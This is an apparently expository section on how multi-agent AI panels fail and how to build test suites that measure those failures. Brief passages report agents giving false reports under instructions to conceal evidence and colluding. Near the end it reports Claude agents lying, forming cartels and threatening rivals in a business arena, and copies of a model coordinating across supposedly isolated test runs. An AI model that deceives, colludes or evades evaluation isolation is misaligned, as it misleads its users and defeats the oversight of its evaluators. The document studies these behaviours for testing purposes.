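Overall, corrections outnumbered collapses by nearly six to one, partly because the panels started with more wrong majorities than right ones. Panels corrected 34% of wrong majorities, and 9% of right majorities collapsed. The experiment didn't include agents revising alone for comparison, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to discussion.

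Some of the medical recoveries may have started from missing answers rather than mistakes. The initial majority was right on only about 7% of the multiple-choice medical questions, which is worse than guessing, and in half of the medical discussions at least one agent gave no definite answer at some point. The simple average of the other five sets is 14.1% corrected and 4.5% collapsed, though on ethics questions discussion did more harm than good.

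Correct minorities usually failed to persuade the group. In 13.5% of discussions, at least one agent outside the majority started with the right answer but the group finished with a wrong one. Groups with such a minority overcame a wrong majority in only 5.8% of discussions.

These figures are consistent with the frequent recoveries because most recoveries did not start with a correct minority. Wrong majorities recovered in 20.7% of discussions, and a correct minority was present at the start in only 5.8%. In the other 15%, the agents seem to have found the answer during the discussion. The panels were better at finding new answers than at recognising a correct answer that one member already had.

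Adding agents made correct minorities less likely to succeed. With three agents, they succeeded in 7.9% of discussions and failed in 11.4%. With seven, they succeeded in 2.5% and failed in 17.7%.

### Overlapping labels

Most failed transcripts receive several labels. In *MAD*, the public version of MAST's data, each transcript has a yes-or-no mark for each of the 14 failure modes. In Luan and colleagues' final labels, each failure falls into an average of 2.8 of the four categories.

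A transcript can receive several failure labels because several things went wrong or because one event fits several definitions. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, an agent that operates a phone app has the required username format but doesn't send it to the supervising agent. The supervising agent doesn't request it, and the logins keep failing. The researchers labelled this as withholding information, but it is also a failure to ask for clarification. Across their data, the highest correlation between two modes was 0.63, and they warn that an AI labeller may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

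Pitre and colleagues classify the same behaviour differently depending on its effect. An answer that keeps changing is a consensus failure if the changes prevent stable agreement, and a recovery failure if they undo a correction.

When labels overlap, a common behaviour can look rare. The taxonomy's sycophancy label, which covers deferring to another agent or to the majority, applies to only 1 of the 3,211 failed transcripts. The subtype for agents that agree because others agree covers much the same behaviour, and it applies to 1,053. The low sycophancy count therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which agents often conformed.

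Two common failure categories will often occur together even if they are unrelated. Pitre and colleagues take the overlap between recovery and consensus failures, which occur together in 78.6% of the failed transcripts, as a sign that the two are connected. But recovery failures occur in 94.9% of the transcripts and consensus failures in 83.4%, so we would expect them to occur together in 0.949 × 0.834 = 79.1% even if they were unrelated.

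The order of events is more informative, but it doesn't establish the cause. After premature consensus, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of other discussions. After ignoring a tool's result, they were 1.4 times as likely to reach premature consensus. Each error may make the other more likely, or a difficult question may lead to both.

### From a label to a cause

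A label describes what happened in a transcript, but the transcript alone rarely shows what caused the failure, meaning something whose removal would have prevented it. For example, when Agent B changes its answer from 10 to 8, the transcript could look the same whether B conformed, was persuaded or was only responding to the request to reconsider.

Attacks and accidents can also receive the same label. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists drifting away from the task as a possible result of both hallucination and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. Using a better model might fix the hallucination but leave the system vulnerable to prompt injection.

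To test a suspected cause, researchers have to change the system and run it again. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, one agent sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive agent's consent, which counts as disobeying a role in MAST. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. In another test, adding a check of the program against its overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. The test set has only 30 programs, so the larger gain is about five more programs.

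Small gains like these could be due to chance, because agents vary so much between runs. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. When a failed run succeeds the second time, that may also be due to chance rather than a repair.

They therefore built a system that uses recorded messages and tool results to replay a failed run up to a chosen step, then adds an instruction and lets the agents continue. Everything before the added instruction stays the same. In the main test, a monitor chose the first step that looked suspicious, and the instruction depended on which of the four categories the problem fell into.

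| Repair method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention at a random step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Full rerun | 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervention at a suspicious step, with a diagnosis | 1 | 20.2% |

So the labels are useful for repair, even though they describe symptoms. The experiment doesn't show whether the choice of step or the instruction produced the repairs, because the successful method changed both. That method also left four-fifths of the failures unrepaired.

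### Taxonomies reasoned from risks

Another way to build a taxonomy is to ask what could go wrong before looking at any transcripts. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, did this for organisations that control all the agents they use. They drew on existing research and illustrated six failure modes with invented cases:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's error spreads through the others and grows.
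- **Communication failures:** agents lose or misread information. In one example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning only that it is out of immediate danger. Another agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
- **Monoculture collapse:** similar models share errors, as described earlier.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.
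- **Deficient theory of mind:** agents misjudge what the others know, want or will do.
- **Mixed motive dynamics:** agents that pursue separate targets produce a bad result for the organisation.

For settings with mixed motives, Reid and colleagues cite a broader scheme from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which has three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, such as when competing sellers keep prices high.

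A taxonomy of this kind can include dangers that have not yet appeared in any transcript, but it doesn't show how often they occur or whether annotators could recognise them. Many of its classes are closer to causes than MAST's are. An annotator can see that an agent withheld a fact, but has to infer that it did so because it misjudged what another agent knew. Cemri and colleagues offer that explanation for several of their modes but don't use it as a label.

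### Failures that the transcripts didn't contain

Researchers who build a taxonomy from transcripts can only derive classes from failures that occur in them. Neither MAST nor Pitre and colleagues' taxonomy has a label for dishonest members or cultural distortion, possibly because neither set of transcripts was designed to produce these failures.

A third taxonomy provides a stronger test because its developers used a similar method on very different transcripts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each with private documents and instructions. Some agents shared interests, while others were opponents, such as a buyer and a seller. The researchers derived 20 failure modes, including falsely claiming to have done something, following a private instruction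 despite contrary evidence, and colluding.

In one security scenario, an agent had private instructions to conceal which machine an attacker had used. Another agent sent it evidence that identified the machine, but the first agent still reported a different one. MAST has no label for this, though an annotator might call it ignoring another agent's input.

This supports the idea that the transcripts determine the labels, but the researchers wrote the instructions telling agents to conceal evidence, and no model colluded unless its prompt suggested it. Their taxonomy shows how agents behave when someone gives them a reason to deceive, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

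The table compares the four taxonomies with the failures covered so far. Some entries are only the closest match.

| Failure | MAST | Pitre and colleagues | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start with the same mistake | None | None | None | Monoculture collapse |
| Agents abandon a right answer | None | Answer drift, premature consensus | None | Conformity bias |
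| A fact known to one agent goes unused | Withholding information, ignoring input | Poor information sharing | Never contacting the agent that has it | Communication failures |
| A member deceives the others | None | None | False claims, collusion | Mixed motives, in part |
| A bad practice spreads | None | None | None | Cascading failures, in part |
| A culture's views are distorted | None | None | None | None |

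The rare labels fit the same pattern. Pitre and colleagues recorded poor information sharing in only 29 of 3,211 transcripts, but most of their tasks did not divide the decisive facts among the agents. Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks did divide them, and groups running most models usually failed.

Dishonesty may also go unlabelled because a transcript doesn't reveal it. An agent that knows the answer is 10 and argues for 8 writes the same messages as one that overlooked the food. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal tasks, the lead agent said an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead had never asked. They note that an outside observer can't distinguish such a mistake from a lie without records of what each agent had and did. Even with those records, an annotator needs to know whose interests the agent serves, because withholding a price limit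 is part of a negotiator's job but withholding evidence from an investigation is a failure.

Taxonomies derived by reasoning about risks also have gaps, but these come from decisions about scope. Reid and colleagues excluded adversarial situations and put little emphasis on deception because they considered unreliable agents a more pressing problem for most organisations. Hammond and colleagues' categories of conflict and collusion can accommodate dishonest agents more easily, but none of their three failure modes specifically covers cultural distortion.

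Labelling more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't fill that gap. Pitre and colleagues' ethics questions each have one accepted answer, so an agent that expressed another culture's moral view would be marked wrong. If it kept to that view, an annotator might label it as refusing to revise. To identify cultural distortion, researchers would need transcripts from panels that represent different cultures, along with survey data on what people in those cultures think. Without the survey data, annotators couldn't tell whether an agent had misstated its assigned culture's view.

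## Turning a taxonomy into a test suite

A taxonomy names failures but doesn't show how often a particular panel will fail. To measure that, a developer needs a test suite, which is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules to rerun after every change to a model or prompt. To turn a failure class into a test, the developer chooses a condition that should provoke the failure, a control arm, an observable outcome, a scoring rule and a threshold for failing.

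### Premature consensus as an example

Pitre and colleagues define premature consensus as agents converging too early, or following a majority, without independently verifying the answer. Two people could read the same transcript and disagree about what counts as "too early", so a test needs an event that can be logged, such as an agent opening a document before the group agrees.

Suppose the party question leaves out the first venue's food charge, which appears only in that venue's price list. Three agents answer without the list, and the experimenter keeps the runs in which all three say 8. The agents then learn that they can open the list, and they discuss the question, each reading two messages that agree with its own answer. If they settle on 8 without opening the list, they have agreed before examining the available evidence.

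The control arm starts from the same saved answers and gives agents the same access to the list, but each agent sees only its own earlier answer. Without this arm, testers would blame discussion even if agents rarely open documents anyway. Another arm could show each agent two contradictory messages. If agents open the list more often in that arm, agreement probably discourages checking.

**Outcome and scoring.** A run counts as premature consensus if all three agents finish with the same answer and none has opened the list. Software can check both conditions from the log, so the test needs no judge model. The score shouldn't depend on whether the answer is right. In half of the tasks, the list should confirm the agents' answer, for instance by stating that food is free, so a panel that never opens it is right by luck.

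Pitre and colleagues' data show why the score should not depend on whether the answer was correct. In the comparison described earlier, premature consensus was much more common in failed discussions than in successful ones, but the labelling model had access to the outcomes. They also compared 152 pairs of discussions, each with one right and one wrong discussion of the same question, and hid the outcomes from the model. It found premature consensus in 134 of these 304 discussions, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. The definitions and questions differed somewhat between the two comparisons, but much of the original gap may have come from the labelling.

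The developer has to set the threshold for failure before seeing the results, or it will be tempting to choose one that the panel passes. Suppose a panel agrees without opening the list in 66 of 300 discussions (22%) and in 30 of 300 control runs (10%). The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 18. If the threshold was 5 points, the panel fails because the whole interval is above it.

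A trial run should also confirm that a single agent with the list open answers 10. Otherwise the test may measure arithmetic.

### Tests for the other failure classes

The next table applies the same procedure to each class of failure covered so far. The thresholds are examples of how far a panel's result may differ from the control arm's, in percentage points unless otherwise noted. A medical panel would need stricter thresholds than a panel that suggests holiday plans.

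| Failure | Condition that should provoke it | Control arm | Scored outcome | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Agents answer the same questions separately | Match rate predicted from other models' wrong answers | Matching wrong answers among joint errors | 10 above |
| Collapse | A panel with a right majority discusses the question | Each agent revises alone from the same first answer | Right majorities that end wrong | 2 above |
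| Premature consensus | Evidence becomes available after agents agree | Each agent revises alone with the same access | Unanimous panels that never opened the evidence | 5 above |
| Unspoken fact | Each agent holds a private fact in a hidden profile | Each agent receives a direct request to list its facts | Private facts that no agent states | 10 above |
| Disregarded fact | Agents state every private fact | A new agent reads the facts without the discussion | Choices of the wrong option | 10 above |
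| Fact lost in discussion | Opening messages contain every critical fact | Agents rewrite their own messages alone | Critical facts missing from all final messages | 10 above |
| Manipulation | One member argues for a wrong answer | A uniform panel and a panel with an honest newcomer | Honest agents' wrong answers | 5 above the uniform panel |
| Spread of a bad practice | Agents see a cheat that another agent wrote | Agents see honest work | Agents that cheat | 2 above |
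| Unwanted group preference | Full-size groups choose between equally good options | Agents choose once, before any contact | Groups that settle on a given option | 10 above or below |
| Cultural distortion | Agents with assigned cultures discuss survey questions | Survey data, and agents that reconsider alone | Value alignment and value diversity | 2 below, on a scale of 100 |
| Language penalty | Agents read a member's message in another language | They read the same message in English | Wrong panel answers | 3 above |

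A panel could pass the collapse test by never changing its answer, so the results should also include how many wrong answers the panel corrected. The manipulation test needs both of its control arms to distinguish the harm caused by manipulation from the loss of useful help.

These test conditions make failures likely, so the measured failure rates don't describe ordinary use. If a hidden profile arises in 4% of a company's real discussions and the panel fails half of the hidden-profile tests, about 2% of the company's discussions should fail for this reason. Estimating the 4% requires a sample of real transcripts.

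### Labelling transcripts or measuring behaviour

Measuring behaviour directly, as in the price-list test, is easy to repeat and always gives the same score for the same log, but it detects only the failures the developer anticipated. Labelling transcripts can reveal other failures, though the labels are less reliable.

Pitre and colleagues' labelling procedure, which breaks each transcript into evidence and tags, came close to the final human labels, with an F1 score of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for specific labels. (F1 combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of true labels found, and 1 is perfect.) When the researchers instead gave models a whole transcript and asked for labels, the results varied widely between models and were especially weak for specific labels.

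Even a fairly accurate labeller can badly overstate a rare failure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain the failure, and the labeller catches 80% of them but also wrongly marks 5% of the others. It reports 16 real cases and 49 false ones, a rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. If a human check has established the labeller's error rates, the developer can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

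Here that gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%.

The choice of transcripts also affects the measured error percentages. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between agents that each see only part of a situation, includes an error analysis of 40 runs per task. The researchers drew these runs from the lowest-scoring 30% and gave each run one main error category. The paper notes that the resulting percentages describe the selected failures, not the whole benchmark.

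Pitre and colleagues had a model label their 304 paired discussions, with safeguards that a test suite could copy. The model could answer "uncertain", and it had to quote the transcript for every error it reported. The researchers then checked the quotations against the transcript. This prevents invented evidence, although a genuine quotation can still fail to support the label.

Most developers will need both methods. They can run behavioural tests after every change and, less often, label a random sample of real transcripts, including successful ones. When labelling reveals a new kind of failure, they can add a test for it.

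### Planting known errors

Developers can avoid some of the uncertainty in labels by planting the errors themselves. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, did this on a large scale:

1. They collected runs that groups of GPT-4o-mini agents completed successfully, with randomness in text generation kept to a minimum. The groups came from six multi-agent systems, one of which was a debate.
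2. They chose an agent and one or more of MAST's 14 failure modes. A second model then introduced the error, either by changing what the agent read or by replacing what it wrote.
3. They let the run continue and kept it only if the group now failed.

This produced 9,533 failed runs in which the researchers knew which agent had gone wrong and how. In the party example, they might replace Agent A's equation with one that leaves out the food.

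Kong and colleagues kept only failed runs, which suited their purpose of training models to diagnose failures. A test of deliberation should keep the successful runs too. If a developer plants 1,000 errors and the panel still answers correctly 700 times, its recovery rate is 70%, which can't be calculated from the failed runs alone.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on their synthetic data. Its F1 score for identifying the faulty agent rose from 35.8% to 76.5% on new planted errors, but only from 49.9% to 51.1% on natural failures. With further training, the score on planted errors kept rising while the score on natural failures fell. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data. They still describe its generalisation as strong, but these figures hardly support that for identifying the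 faulty agent. On natural failures, the score for naming the type of error improved more, from 1.6% to 9.9%, but stayed low.

A developer can make planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that agents made in earlier runs. Vaid's experiments suggest this matters, since agents copied a cheat written by another agent far more often than one written by the experimenters.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

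When a panel fails a test, the developer needs to know where the failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for finding that point. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts identified this error in 184 failures from 127 systems. They spent 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

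Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that Who&When omits information developers normally have, because it records what agents wrote but not what they read. They judged that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably traced without those inputs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records and lets researchers rerun the systems.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports some of the newest scores. Its method works backwards from the final answer, following handovers between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. It then gives a model the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline. The paper also tests the method on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps.

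| Benchmark and method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

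Better models account for part of the progress. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a whole Who&When record at once, it found the correct step 28.3% of the time. CoLFA raised this to 46.2%, although the best competing method reached 44.0%. The model received the task's correct answer on Who&When but not on LongRCA, so length alone doesn't explain the difference between the Who&When and LongRCA scores.

Showing a model more text can make its diagnosis worse. When Luo and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash the complete record on LongRCA instead of CoLFA's selection, its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3% and it used 2.3 times as many tokens.

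These benchmarks also depend on how they assign blame. Suppose Agent A leaves out the food and Agent B, whose job is to check A's work, misses the mistake. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, A made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame B, because the panel could still have recovered until B missed it. Kong and colleagues would name whichever agent they had tampered with. A method could therefore lose points on one benchmark for an answer that counts as correct on another.

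Some panel failures have no single decisive step. If all three agents overlook the food independently, correcting one of them still leaves a wrong majority, unless the corrected agent persuades another. The shared-error test is more informative for these failures. For other failures, current methods can help a person choose which part of a long transcript to read first, but they misidentify the decisive step too often to replace that person. Luo and colleagues haven't tested whether their diagnoses lead to successful repairs.

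### How many runs a test needs

A small test can easily miss a large difference. In the debates described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.15% of its correct majorities and Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.46%. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

correct majorities. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. Here, n = 7.85 × (0.0210 + 0.0774) / 0.0631², or about 194. Sonnet had only 93.

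Only questions with a correct initial majority count, so the total number of questions has to be higher. Sonnet started with a correct majority 77.5% of the time and would need about 250 questions, while Llama, at 50.7%, would need about 385. Smaller differences take many more questions to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 2.15% from one twice as high takes about 1,060 correct majorities per model.

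A suite with many tests also produces more false alarms. If a developer ran the table's 11 tests independently on a panel with no faults, each at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%. Dividing the 5% among the tests keeps the overall risk below 5%, but raises the number of correct majorities required for the Sonnet and Llama comparison from 194 to about 335.

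A test can produce no failures even when the true failure rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 runs, this chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so 300 clean runs rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n, so a developer who wants to rule out rates above 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs.

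This works only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and repeats of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for effective votes also applies here and gives 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent runs. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 5%.

A test suite should run each task several times, because the same panel can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed web tasks three times each from the beginning, and the original failure recurred in only 68% of reruns. A developer who applied a useless fix and reran the task once would therefore see the original failure disappear about a third of the time.

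All three reruns reproduced the failure in 41% of cases. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring, this figure would be 31% (0.68³), so some failures must recur more reliably than others. Replaying the recorded messages up to a chosen step raised the recurrence rate to 81%, which makes replay a better way to test a fix.

**Finding rare failures.** Pitre and colleagues measured how many failed transcripts it takes to find at least one example of each label. Samples of 50 contained all the broad categories and an average of 81% of the 26 specific labels. That average rose to 95% with 500 transcripts and 99% with 2,000.

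One example is too few to measure a rate, and random sampling can miss rare failures. Poor information sharing appeared in 29 of the 3,211 failures, so a random sample of 50 of them has about a 37% chance of including it. A test that gives each agent a private fact creates an opportunity for this failure in every run.

### Errors in the measurement

Even a simple count of right and wrong majorities depends on rules that readers rarely see. Li and colleagues checked two of these rules on 1,620 debates.

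It is safer for a test suite to record ties as a separate result than to pick a winner. In 321 of the 3,240 majority counts before and after discussion (9.9%), two or more answers tied for the most votes, and the software chose whichever came first in the alphabet. Suppose three agents answer B, D and F, and the right answer is B. The software records a correct majority for B. If the agents then agree on D, it records a collapse, although the panel had no majority before discussion.

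The other rule covers how software extracts an answer from text. Li and colleagues' parser first looks for a phrase such as "Final Answer: C". If it finds no clear statement, it eventually takes the last option letter anywhere in the response. An agent that reaches its length limit after writing "this rules out D" would then count as having chosen D. Without this fallback, the parser could classify only 957 debates, and 55 of those changed class, for example from collapse to preserved. Collapses are rare, so a few misread answers can change their rate considerably.

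Such details can reverse a conclusion. Mistral Small 4's debates on graduate-level science showed a net gain of one correct answer, but this became a net loss of one after Li and colleagues excluded four questions that had no valid initial majority. Neither figure is convincing evidence of a real effect.

Tests with written answers often need a judge model, which may favour answers from its own model family or make the same mistakes as the panel. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which uses a model to look for defects in benchmarks, lists judge bias as one of them, giving the example of an evaluator that penalises a valid answer for differing from the expected one.

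A bias does the most harm to a comparison when it favours one arm, and little harm when it affects both equally. If discussion makes answers longer and the judge gives long answers higher scores, discussion will appear to improve quality. The test should therefore hide from the judge which arm produced each answer, and people should check a sample of its decisions on answers from each arm.

A model may have seen a published test and its answers during training. An agent that remembers the answer doesn't need to learn it from the others, so a panel can seem good at sharing evidence when its members are only recalling the solution. Memorised answers also leave fewer mistakes for discussion to correct.

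One precaution is to generate new versions of each task. If the first venue in the party example charges $180 plus $10 per guest and the second charges $30 per guest, the answer becomes 9, and the mistaken answer that leaves out the food becomes 6. For a hidden profile, the developer can also test agents that know only the shared facts, which favour the wrong option. If these agents often choose the right option, they may have seen the task before.

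Agents can also affect one another across runs, which breaks the independence that the sample-size calculations assume. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Some used accounts that other agents had created. Each run therefore needs its own isolated environment, unless the developer wants to study contact between runs.

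### Warnings during a discussion

Researchers can also use a test suite to develop warnings for real discussions. Pitre and colleagues trained a model to predict, after each round, whether a particular error would begin in the next round. The model used 40 features of the agents' answers and stated confidence, such as how many agents had just changed their answers, but not the text of their messages. The table shows the results for the 304 paired discussions.

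| Error | Errors predicted in advance | Warnings that were right | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of never warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 69% | 60% | 66% | 56% |
| No recovery after disagreement | 70% | 52% | 58% | 55% |
| No recovery after a missing answer | 74% | 88% | 89% | 69% |

The paper's introduction overstates these results by calling the recall (the share of errors predicted in advance) "very high". For premature consensus, the model missed 31% of cases, and two in five of its warnings were false. The introduction also lists persistent wrong framing and oscillating consensus among the predicted errors, but the results table covers neither.

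Simple rules compete well with the trained model. A rule that warns whenever the agents disagree caught 97% of cases of premature consensus, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. For missing answers, a rule that warns whenever an agent fails to answer caught 92% of cases, and 74% of its warnings were correct, making it about as good overall as the trained model.

In Li and colleagues' data, a model using only information from before the discussion ranked a debate that collapsed as riskier than one that didn't 67% of the time. Adding information from the first round raised this to 77%, but by then 59% of the collapses had already begun, so a warning would often have come too late to prevent them.

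Pitre and colleagues suggest matching the response to the warning, for example by checking the evidence before the agents agree. They didn't test whether this improves the final answers. Premature consensus was about as common in discussions that reached the right answer as in those that reached a wrong one, so many of these checks would only confirm a correct answer.

### Group-level testing in practice

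Developers publish few group-level tests of this kind. In late August 2026, Anderson reviewed the system cards that AI companies publish about their models' abilities and risks. The only multi-agent evaluations Anderson found were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Claude Opus 5. Cards published since may contain more.

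Vending Bench Arena shows why testing several agents together is useful. Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. But the arena tests competition, so it doesn't show whether agents that are supposed to cooperate would share evidence or abandon a correct answer.

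The UK AI Security Institute observed the coordination during cybersecurity testing. This is evidence of group behaviour in an official evaluation, but it does not establish how often such behaviour occurs or what provokes it.

No published suite appears to cover error, manipulation and cultural distortion together. Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 come fairly close, since they include hidden profiles, a lying source and copies of a model that make the same choices, but they don't include cultural viewpoints. The studies of cultural personas have no dishonest members.

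Separate tests can miss the side effects of a fix. Adversarial training, for example, might make agents harder to mislead but also less willing to accept a decisive fact from an honest member. A combined suite would run every test on the same panel before and after such a change. It would also include larger groups and panels of different models.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) suggests an easier way to begin, by extending general benchmarks with sections that provoke known weaknesses. Developers could do the same for deliberation by giving a panel some of their existing test questions and dividing the evidence among its members. This would test for hidden profiles fairly easily, but testing for cultural distortion would still require current survey data and reviewers who speak the languages involved.

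The thresholds also lack an empirical basis. To set them properly, researchers would have to follow panels in real use and check whether those that score badly on a test later cause more harm than those that pass.
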